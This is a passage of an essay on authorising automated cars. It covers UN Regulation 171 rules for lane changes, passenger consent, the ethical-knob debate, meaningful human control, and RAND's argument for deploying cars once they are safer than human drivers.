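2. It shows the driver a visual request, early enough to leave time for an answer.
3. The driver agrees. Without that agreement, or while the car is warning the driver about inattention, the manoeuvre cannot begin.
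4. The system checks again that the lane is clear, that the reason still exists and that it can hold the car steady afterwards. If a check fails, it must not go ahead, even though the driver has said yes.
5. The indicator normally flashes for at least 3 seconds before a front tyre crosses the line, and the car starts drifting towards the line during that time.
6. The car crosses, settles in the new lane and turns the indicator off.

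When the driver approves an overtaking move, they approve its direction and approximate time. The system still chooses the exact moment, the steering and the gap, which matters a good deal to any driver coming up behind. For lane changes in general, the system must be designed so that an approaching driver need not brake harder than 3 m/s², and so that the distance between the cars never falls below the distance the car changing lanes travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the crossing begins, provided the system has had the approaching car fully in view for at least one second of the sideways drift.

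If the changing car travels at speed v, the approaching one is faster by u, and braking starts after A seconds, the smallest permissible gap is

gap = uA + u²/(2 × 3) + v × 1

If the car changing lanes is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and the approaching car at 130 km/h, the speed difference u is 8.3 m/s. The terms are then 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 m, which add up to a gap of about 43 m. If the system has not had the approaching car in view for long enough, A rises to 1.4 seconds and the gap to about 51 m. For a confirmed lane change, the system should also aim not to make the other driver brake at all unless traffic requires it.

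No driver works this out before pressing a button, and a glance in the mirror gives only a rough idea of it. Confirmation is better understood as permission for the system to act if its own checks succeed. It is still useful because it gives the driver a reason to look in the mirror just before the car moves, and the driver may know something that the system does not, such as that the motorway exit is 400 m away. The regulation lets one confirmation cover a connected series of moves with a single purpose, such as changing lanes and then turning at a junction, but the driver can foresee less when agreeing to a longer series.

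### From asking to announcing

International rules have moved away from requiring the driver's agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments to the older Regulation 79 in 2018 allowed automated lane changes that the driver starts. Those rules confined lane-changing systems to motorways. Regulation 171 removed that restriction, as ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way* explains, and added manoeuvres that the system proposes. The regulation's original text left the paragraphs on requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres mostly blank, reserved for later.

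A first set of amendments added provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for systems that do not prompt the driver to keep hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). The amendments have been binding on the countries that apply the regulation since 26 September 2025, and United Nations (2025) records that none of those countries objected.

A second set of amendments extends both permissions. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, they let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Countries have six months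 from formal notification to object, so the amendments are probably not yet binding.

In January 2026 the Chinese delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of the rules were safe enough before the group loosened them, and the Norwegian delegate raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments was meant to add new uses, not to fix safety faults in the previous one. This explained the purpose of the amendments but did not answer the question. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring of drivers but still recorded a reservation, because combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

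Frank Mütze of ETSC makes the same complaint more sharply. He says the driver stays fully liable in law, while the job becomes watching a machine for long periods and stepping in within "a split second". There is a reasonable case for fewer confirmation requests. Constant requests are a nuisance, and people who get many of them tend to agree without looking, which is not really authorisation. But fewer requests leave the driver with less to do and just as much responsibility, which is hard to defend if the driver is meant to be in control.

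The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of tests, the first such approval in Europe (CNA, *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*). RDW said that the car is not self-driving and that the driver "must always maintain control" (CBS News, *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands*). Six days after the approval, ETSC wrote to RDW that the functions appeared to go beyond even the second set of amendments (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

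### What a passenger would have to agree to

A robotaxi has no driver to confirm its decisions, so supporters of passenger consent focus on the passenger, who bears the risk. In an ordinary taxi, a frightened passenger can tell the driver to slow down or stop, and the driver has a strong reason to listen because a crash would hurt them too. Robotaxi passengers lose that power, and supporters want the company to replace it with something that works.

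Medical ethics offers the most developed account of what such consent involves. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish real authorisation, which a person gives knowingly and freely, from whatever satisfies an institution's rules for consent, such as a signature on a form. A rider who taps "agree" has given the second kind of consent. Whether the rider has also given the first depends on what was disclosed, whether the rider understood it and agreed freely, and whether the rider can withdraw.

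A rider deciding whether to get in would want to know that nobody in the car can drive it, how often such cars crash on similar roads, what known faults the company is still fixing, and what the stop control does. Terms of service are a poor place to look for this, because lawyers write them chiefly to settle who owes what after something goes wrong. Ride-hailing companies' terms typically cover accounts, payment, conduct in the car, cabin cameras and how to bring a claim, along with general warnings about the limits of the service. Waymo publishes crash statistics, but riders have to find them separately. Anyone booking a Waymo at the end of November 2026 would have had good reason to want to know about the recall of its whole driverless fleet.

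Longer terms of service would do little to help riders understand the risks, because hardly anyone reads them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. Its terms took at least 15 minutes to read, but the students who opened them spent an average of 51 seconds. Almost all the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed a clause giving up their first-born child as payment. A few plain sentences on the booking screen would help more. Riders should know the main risks and what they can do during the trip, but they don't need to understand neural networks, just as patients don't need to understand pharmacology.

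Riders in Las Vegas opt in to driverless cars. This is more voluntary than being matched with one, as riders in Dubai can be, especially if refusing the match means a long wait. Riders would have even less choice if robotaxis became so cheap that human drivers left the market. Children cannot consent, so a parent has to do it for them.

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, lets the subject of an experiment end it. A commercial taxi ride is not an experiment in that sense, but it also continues after the passenger has agreed to it, and conditions can change on the way, so the passenger may want to withdraw that consent. Liu and Xu note that a design defeats the purpose of human control if it stops a human decision from taking effect. A stop button would do this if the software could ignore it, or if pressing it only put the passenger in a queue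 for customer support.

The power to withdraw has limits even in medicine. A patient under anaesthetic cannot stop the operation, and an airline passenger cannot get off at 10,000 m, yet we usually think that both have consented, because stopping halfway would be more dangerous than finishing. A rider in a robotaxi in the middle lane of a motorway is in a similar position for a minute or so. The rider can properly demand that the trip end promptly, but not instantly, since the car may reasonably look for a safer place to stop. It would not be reasonable for the car to carry on to the destination.

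### People outside the car

Even perfect consent from the passenger does not cover the cyclists and roadside workers who share the risk. If the risk is acceptable only with consent, using the car seems to wrong everyone it passes.

Defenders of passenger consent can point out that cyclists never consented to human drivers either, including tired and drunk ones. Roads would be unusable if each person could veto every risk that others create. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes this argument more carefully in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from people's right not to have others expose them to danger, and allows exceptions where the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them. Pedestrians, for instance, accept some danger from delivery vans because they too receive deliveries.

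Hansson's condition is harder to meet than a reduction in total deaths. If driverless cars made travel safer for their passengers but more dangerous for cyclists, total deaths might still fall, but cyclists could fairly object. If the cars also made the street safer for cyclists, as their makers expect, that objection would be much weaker. Finding out whether they do requires crash data for each group of road users, and a passenger's agreement to ride doesn't provide it.

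Another reply is that elected governments consent on the public's behalf when they allow the cars onto the road. This is persuasive where the authority listens to the people at risk and can withdraw its permission, as California's did over construction workers on freeways. But it moves the decision from the passenger to the state. The company owes it to the rider to ask for consent, but the rider's consent cannot entitle the car to use a public street.

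### Whether occupants may choose whom the car protects

The conflict between people inside and outside the car is starkest in an imagined crash where the car can save either its passenger or some pedestrians. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys that asked 1,928 Americans about such cases. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%.

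The participants were much less keen to own such a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 59 if the government did not regulate the matter and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a rule most people consider moral might slow the adoption of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. These answers were about hypothetical purchases in 2015, though, and may not apply to people who hail a robotaxi rather than buy a car.

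In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed letting the occupant choose whose safety the car favours. Their control runs from "altruist", which favours people outside the car, through "impartial" to "egoist", which favours those inside. For example, if swerving carries a 10% risk of killing the passenger and braking straight ahead carries a 30% risk of killing a pedestrian, a car set to "impartial" swerves. It would brake straight ahead only if the setting counted the passenger's life as worth more than three times the pedestrian's.

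The argument for a knob that lets the occupant choose whom the car protects is partly legal. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms a stranger to escape immediate death, because we cannot expect people to sacrifice themselves. A programmer who makes the same decision months earlier, in no danger, can hardly use that excuse. The knob returns the choice, and the responsibility, to someone whose life is at stake. But the occupant also sets it calmly, before any emergency, which weakens the comparison with a driver in a panic.

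Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that letting people choose their car's ethics setting would leave everybody worse off. Each occupant gains a little from a selfish setting whatever others choose, but once everyone has chosen one, each person faces cars set to put their own occupants first whenever they are outside their own car. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices produce a result nobody wants, and conclude that the state should impose one setting designed to minimise harm.

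Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, reached narrower conclusions in June 2017. Its 20 rules put human life above property and animals. They forbid distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and forbid offsetting one victim against another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. The commission also held that no standard rule can settle genuine dilemmas in advance.

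Timing may explain why the rules seem both to prohibit and to permit counting lives. A policy that lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger differs from choosing a particular person to die so that others may live. Germany wrote the ban on weighing personal characteristics into its law on driverless cars in 2021.

The German rules suggest a limit to Liu and Xu's proposal that society should agree on crash priorities. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues gathered about 40 million answers to crash dilemmas from 233 countries and territories, and found a strong general preference for sparing the young. The German commission forbids giving the young priority in this way. If the commission is right, some priorities are unacceptable even when a large majority supports them.

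I think the case against the egoist end of the knob is stronger than the case for it, because an occupant who selects it authorises danger to other people. The altruist end is easier to defend, since adults may accept extra risk for themselves. But they may not accept it on behalf of a friend or child in the next seat, so even that setting would suit only someone travelling alone.

### The choices that come up every day

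Such dilemmas are extremely rare. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a car driving 12,000 miles a year at that rate would be involved in one death about every 7,000 years. Only a small fraction of fatal crashes offer any choice between victims. A car with enough time and information to choose between two people usually has enough to brake, and a simple policy of braking hard in its own lane handles most emergencies. The research models that often failed to slow for a visible pedestrian had a more basic problem than choosing whom to spare.

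Cars do constantly distribute smaller risks among road users. Noah Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), argues that these risks deserve the attention that trolley dilemmas get. A car passing a cyclist while a lorry approaches must choose its lane position. Moving left gives the cyclist more room but brings the passenger closer to the lorry. Waiting behind the cyclist protects both but delays everyone. The danger in any single pass is tiny, but a large fleet makes the same choice many thousands of times a day, so a difference of a few centimetres can eventually affect who gets hurt.

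In cars with driver assistance, occupants already make some of these choices. Regulation 171 lets a driver select a following distance of less than 2 seconds, as long as the car displays the setting or gives a notice at first use. At 110 km/h, cutting the gap from 2 seconds to 1 shortens it from 61 m to 31 m, and the people in the car ahead bear part of the extra risk. Officials made the same kind of choice for everyone when they set 3 m/s² as the limit on how hard a lane change may make another driver brake.

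Speed is perhaps the clearest example. The original Regulation 171 forbids a setting that lets the driver exceed the detected limit by a standard margin. Tesla's European approval was looser and until recently let its software exceed the limit by up to 50%. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported on 3 November that the cap would fall to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55. Braking at 8 m/s², the car then needs about 15 m to stop once the brakes act, instead of 27 m. Tesla requested the change and RDW approved it, so a company and a regulator decided how much extra danger a supervising driver may impose on people crossing the road.

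## The case for authorising the system before it drives

A driver's or passenger's agreement covers neither split-second braking nor the people outside the car. Two other views therefore place the main human decision earlier, when people design the system and allow it onto the road. Supporters of meaningful human control say that people can control a car without touching it if the car responds to the right human reasons and somebody can properly answer for what it does. Supporters of the superior-safety view think a car needs no further authorisation if it demonstrably crashes less than human drivers do, and that giving a person a veto may make it more dangerous.

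An example makes the two easier to compare. A car is driving itself through a town at 50 km/h at dusk. A woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb, and the car brakes.

### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input after launch. Campaigners, notably the group Article 36, argued that humans, not algorithms, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments agreed, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that nobody had a detailed account of what made control meaningful.

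Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, wanted a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Roorda thought that commanders kept enough control if they followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launch, so nobody would need to take part in the attack itself.

The same disagreement applies to braking. Some automated cars could be under human control if careful decisions beforehand are enough, but none can be if control requires a human decision each time the car brakes.

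### The responsibility gap

Control matters here because it is linked to responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how we usually deal with accidents. If a machine works as described in its manual, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. Control passes to the operator through the manual, which explains what the machine will do.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. No operator told the lifts to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Blaming either would be unjust, and Matthias calls this lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap.

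Adding a supervisor does not always close the gap. Matthias holds that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or that works too fast for them to control in real time. Both conditions can apply to a car that brakes in a fraction of a second.

His argument fits cars imperfectly, because his hardest cases are machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. A carmaker can freeze the software and test it before sending it to the fleet. But nobody may know that the car is slow to recognise people in dark coats at dusk unless someone tests for it.

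In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps, which Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, adopt. Suppose the car hits the woman:

- There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves the blame.
- There is a moral accountability gap if the people involved cannot explain, even to each other, why the car failed to brake.
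- There is a public accountability gap if the officials responsible for approving the car cannot explain its behaviour to the public.
- There is an active responsibility gap if, before the crash, nobody was aware, able and motivated enough to check how the car behaved at dusk.

The active responsibility gap matters most for authorisation, because closing it could prevent the crash. A company that compensates the woman's family may settle the legal claim without closing any of the four gaps.

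### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their answer on a theory of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people control their actions when the process behind a decision responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that process to include machines, so a car's software can be part of how its designers act. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

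Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it covers what would have happened as well as what did. A car that brakes for the woman should also have braked if she had worn a pale coat, pushed a bicycle or crossed away from a marked crossing, and it should not have braked for a shadow.

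A system can give good results while relying on the wrong features. One well-known image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without mistakes, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car could similarly learn to brake for the white stripes of a crossing instead of the people on it. It would pass every test at a crossing and still hit someone crossing elsewhere.

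The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

It matters that the same person understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility for when it drives. An engineer might know that the car is slow to detect dark clothing at dusk, but assume that the operations manager decides when the cars go out. The manager might accept that responsibility, but believe that the cameras work as well at dusk as at noon. Between them, these two employees have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but neither keeps the cars in the depot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure between programmers and military commanders, and count it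 as a responsibility gap.

Tracing also explains how someone can be responsible for a decision that takes milliseconds. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose earlier to drink and drive. In much the same way, an engineer who chose a braking threshold months ago can be responsible for how the car brakes now.

Neither condition guarantees that the car behaves well. A company could make its cars brake late to give passengers a smoother ride and still satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a similar result in the case of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully. The attack is wrong, but it is under human control, and the commander is plainly to blame.

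### Hands on the wheel without control

A supervising driver may have her hands on the wheel when the software fails to detect a woman in a dark coat. The driver would do almost anything to avoid hitting the woman, but unless she notices the mistake and acts in time, the car's behaviour does not track her reasons and would be the same if she were indifferent.

The driver may also fall short on tracing. She probably knows that the law holds her responsible, but if nobody has told her that the system struggles with dark clothing in low light, she doesn't understand what she is supposed to be supervising. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody currently is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand their cars' assistance functions.

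*Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) discusses a much worse example from aviation, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Faulty sensors misled a new automatic control system. The trained pilots at the controls did not understand the system or even know that Boeing had installed it, and they did not manage to intervene.

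A driverless car could meet both conditions better. For tracking, its designers have to decide whose reasons count. The woman's interest in staying alive comes first. Passengers and the drivers behind want the car not to brake hard for every shadow, and the public, through its traffic laws, has already decided much about who must give way.

Designers build these reasons into the car through choices that look purely technical. Suppose the software puts the probability that the dim shape is a person about to cross at 20% when she is 25 m away and at 50% when she is 14 m away. With a latency of 0.25 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 15.5 m to stop. If it is set to brake at 20%, it stops with 9.5 m to spare. If it is set to brake at 50%, it hits her at about 18 km/h. The lower threshold also means more sudden stops for shadows, which can cause rear-end crashes, so designers who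 choose a threshold are weighing her safety against other people's.

Tracing requires that somebody approved driving at dusk. That person should have seen the test results for dark clothing in low light, have the power to keep the cars off the road after sunset, and know that the woman's family could rightly demand an explanation from them. If so, a person controls how the car responds to her, even though nobody is driving it.

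The designers can also change the car's surroundings. A car that cannot cope safely with pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control on a road where it never meets any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for this purpose.

### Turning the conditions into requirements

An engineer cannot test for "relevant human reasons". From 2017 to 2021, engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands worked to make the two conditions more usable. Santoni de Sio and colleagues bring their results together.

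The "proximity scale" used for tracking arranges reasons, and the people who hold them, by how close they are to what the car is doing. An occupant's intention to slow down now sits at the near end. Wider plans and goals, and the values behind traffic law, lie further away. The scale does not rank reasons by importance, so the law on giving way may properly outweigh an occupant's wish to get home quickly. It is useful mainly because it includes distant people, such as legislators, as possible controllers alongside the driver.

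For tracing, they use a scoring method called an evaluation cascade. Assessors score everyone involved, up to a maximum of 5, on four aspects. They take the best individual score for each aspect, then carry forward whichever is lower, that score or the running result. This stops a high score for physical control from making up for poor understanding. The Delft researchers tried it on a car that either a person or the software could drive:

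| Aspect | Running score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Someone or something has operational control | 5 |
| A human is involved | 4 |
| A human understands the system and its effects | 2 |
| A human understands their own moral responsibility | 2 |

The final score was therefore 2. Establishing who or what was driving the car was easy, but finding anyone who properly understood it was much harder.

The cascade has a flaw, however, because it takes the best score for each aspect separately, and those scores can come from different people. For example, the engineer might score 5 for understanding the car and 1 for feeling responsible, while the manager scores 1 and 5. If the scores for control and involvement are also high, the cascade returns 5, although the original theory counts this divided situation as a gap. It would be better to take the lower of each person's two scores and then use the highest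 of those, which gives 1 in this example and is about right.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) propose four properties that developers can work towards while building a system. All four can be applied to the case of the woman at dusk.

| Property | What it would mean at dusk |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays within it | The company states whether the car should drive at dusk among pedestrians, as well as whether it can |
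| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits | The car represents the woman well enough to protect her, and staff know when it may miss her |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Whoever answers for driving at dusk can stop it |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to decisions by people who know they are responsible | Records connect the late braking to the threshold, and the threshold to whoever approved it |

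An ordinary operational design domain describes where the car can work, and the moral version adds where it ought to work. A hammer, for example, can injure someone but is meant for nails. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral domain's boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and many relevant considerations have no natural unit of measurement.

Making the car's picture of the road compatible with a human's raises the question of whether the car needs to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her height, age and intentions. More detail could help it slow down earlier for a child. It would also give the car information that Germany's ethics commission forbids it to use in choosing between victims, so designers would have to control what the software does with it.

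The property about responsibility is perhaps the most useful in practice. It follows a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues that nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority. A supervising driver has full authority to brake, but if she cannot realistically notice the failure in time, she lacks the ability, and making her fully responsible is unfair.

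Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that explicit records go further than the original tracing condition. They arrived at all four properties through structured discussion among researchers from several disciplines. The properties are sensible design proposals rather than a tested method.

### Whether cars on the road meet the conditions

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, argue that current practice does not provide this control, drawing on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The participants broadly agreed that drivers at Levels 2 and 3 often misunderstand their role, trust the system too much, or don't know which mode the car is in. They also distinguished nominal liability, where a rule names someone as accountable, from responsibility that the person can actually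 exercise.

This is fairly weak evidence. It comes from a discussion among eleven people, held after a presentation on why meaningful human control matters, and includes no measurements. The paper also describes Level 3 drivers as having to monitor the car, which SAE International's definition does not require. Its complaints about drivers are still plausible, because they agree with the other research that Calvert and Zgonnikov cite. They apply less directly to robotaxis, where a company could meet the tracing condition without any driver.

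The workshop's participants wanted certification for every kind of car to cover software updates too, because companies change the software after approval. An update that makes the ride smoother might also make the car brake later for a pedestrian in a dark coat, and the person who approved the earlier version would not have authorised that change.

### Whose reasons, how to measure them, and whether this is control

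Critics of meaningful human control often begin by questioning the word "relevant", because the theory does not specify whose wishes the car should track. The passenger wants a smooth ride, the woman wants the car to stop, and the company wants trips to finish on time.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that "reasons" is also ambiguous, since it might mean whatever motivates people or what in fact counts in favour of an action. On the first reading, a car could satisfy the condition by responding to a reckless company's motives. Veluwenkamp prefers the second, which requires designers to work through some ethical questions before they can tell whether the car is under control.

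Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, discuss a proposal to make automated cars drive more like people so that others can predict them. If most drivers speed on a certain street, the car would speed there too. It would then be tracking the reasons of local drivers, and its designers would in effect have replaced the legislators who set the limit. Pedestrians also adapt, and if they learn that the cars always stop, some may start stepping out in front of them, which makes even a very cautious threshold less safe than it looks.

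Defenders reply that every account of authorisation has to decide whose interests count, and that theirs at least makes the decision visible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think that society has to make that decision, and that nobody can standardise it once and for all. The reply is reasonable, but it limits how useful the theory is to a regulator. An inspector can use the theory to check whether the car tracks the reasons the public has chosen, but not to decide what those reasons should be.

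Measurement is another difficulty. The Delft researchers accept that responsibility will always have a qualitative side. They tried to express tracking in equations using a simulated car learning to overtake a cyclist, with safety and punctual arrival as the reasons to be tracked, but could not find a workable equation for changing social values. They did most of their work at a desk or in simulation, with little feedback from real roads.

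Scoring meaningful human control with a single number is probably a mistake. Several of its parts are easy to check separately. Testers can measure how far away the car detects dark coats at different light levels. An auditor can ask whether the manager who approved driving at dusk had read those results and could have refused. If she hadn't read them or couldn't have refused, there is a gap in human control regardless of the overall score.

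The hardest objection is that control divided among so many people is not control. Legislators write the traffic rules, engineers choose a threshold and a manager signs a form. None of them knows the woman exists. In ordinary speech, being in control of a car means being able to change what it does as it drives.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that people can control things at a distance in space and time. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the result because she knowingly chose a random method. Pilots defer by default to the collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies, and much of their responsibility lies in checking beforehand that the equipment will let them do their job. They also rely on engineers and inspectors, so any of these people may be responsible for a failure.

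The coin is an imperfect comparison, because whoever tosses it knows both possible outcomes, while designers cannot list every street scene. They can, however, control the car's policy. They decide how the car will treat people in dark coats at dusk, and they can revise that decision when they learn that it works badly. This control is enough to make someone responsible, but it does not extend to the moment when the woman steps out. It also gives her no control, since the designers may take her interests fully into account without ever asking what she thinks.

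### Safer than a human driver

On the superior-safety view, this attention to reasons and understanding is misplaced, because what the woman wants is for the car not to hit her. If it hits fewer people than human drivers do, she is better off, whether or not an engineer can explain why.

Developers and their allies argue that delaying self-driving cars leads to avoidable deaths. ITS Digest's *Autonomous Vehicles Would Have Saved Lives in California and New York* reports an estimate by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that full deployment could have prevented 1,300 road deaths in California from 2020 to 2022. The group's head, Adam Kovacevich, says the cars don't drive drunk, speed or get distracted, and are demonstrably safer. No company then had nearly enough cars for full deployment, so the estimate is better read as the possible benefit than as a count of deaths that regulators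 caused.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND make the more careful argument. They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any conditions they explored. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the shorter term, the 10% policy did better in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

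RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The number of lives automated cars save in a year is roughly the number of deaths without them, times the share of miles they drive, times how much safer they are. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Against that baseline, automated cars that covered a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer would save about 370 lives a year. At 80% of miles and 90% safer, they would save nearly 27,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes late, when the cars are both common and much safer, and early deployment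 saves so many lives mainly because it brings those years forward.

The case depends on two assumptions. The first is that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because their software learns from experience. In the early scenario, they become about 90% safer by 2035. The second is that an earlier launch leads to earlier widespread use. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model predicts neither. Users supply their own assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

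If developers can learn nearly as much from simulation and small supervised fleets, waiting does less harm. The early scenario's timetable has not come true, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020 and driverless cars are still mostly robotaxis. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the missed date does not refute the comparison between them. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder and the president of Nuro, an automated vehicle developer, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

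In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compares the cars to new human drivers, whom we license at a fairly low standard because they have to be on the road to become good. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but every car in a fleet can share the same weakness, such as driving poorly at dusk, whereas a teenager's mistake is limited to one driver.

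Kalra and Groves do not recommend deploying the cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. A public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. Kalra thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, but says there is no accepted way to tell when a particular car has reached it.

### How a veto can add risk

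Supporters of the superior-safety view reply that the driver-control calculation in favour of a second decision-maker is incomplete. It includes the hazards that the software misses and the driver catches, but omits the good decisions by the software that a driver might spoil.

Suppose the software makes the wrong decision in one emergency out of 1,000. A person with a veto corrects half of those mistakes, but also wrongly overrides one good decision in 1,000. Over a million emergencies, the software alone makes 1,000 mistakes. The person corrects 500 of them and introduces 999 new ones, which leaves 1,499. More generally, if the software is wrong with probability q, the person corrects a wrong decision with probability r and spoils a right one with probability f, the veto reduces mistakes only if

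q × r > (1 − q) × f

As the software improves, q shrinks, so the person has fewer mistakes to correct and more good decisions they could wrongly override. They therefore have to be more careful, even though the job is duller.

People do sometimes override a safety system when they should have followed it. In July 2002 two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew received an instruction to climb from their collision-avoidance system, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew was also descending, following the instruction from their own system. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

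The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. A driver who grabs the wheel and swerves into oncoming traffic may kill someone, whereas a passenger who presses a stop button for no good reason usually only makes everyone late, provided the car stops somewhere safe. The argument against letting people steer in an emergency is therefore strong, but the argument against letting them end the trip is much weaker.

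MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) concludes that human drivers cannot provide a reliable backstop for automated cars. That doesn't mean the software is ready to drive alone, because the report also describes safe perception as fundamentally unsolved at the time and warns that these systems tend to fail unpredictably. If neither the software nor the supervisor is reliable on a given road, the sensible choice may be to keep the car off it.

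### Where a good average is not enough

Evidence that a car is safer overall does not show that it is safer for the woman at dusk. The car could be 10% better than human drivers across all its miles and still be worse at seeing dark coats in poor light. This is a realistic worry, given that Cicchino found no reduction in pedestrian crashes from automatic braking on unlit roads at night. Supporters of the superior-safety view can accept the point and ask for separate evidence on pedestrians after sunset, in which case they no longer rely on a single average.

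Matthias's deeper objection is that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not establish who is responsible when one fails. Similarly, a low crash rate can justify letting the cars drive and still leave nobody able to explain a particular crash.

Defenders of the superior-safety view can reply that we often accept help we don't understand. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because patients were far better off with them. Likewise, few people would choose a more dangerous car because its maker could better explain how it worked.

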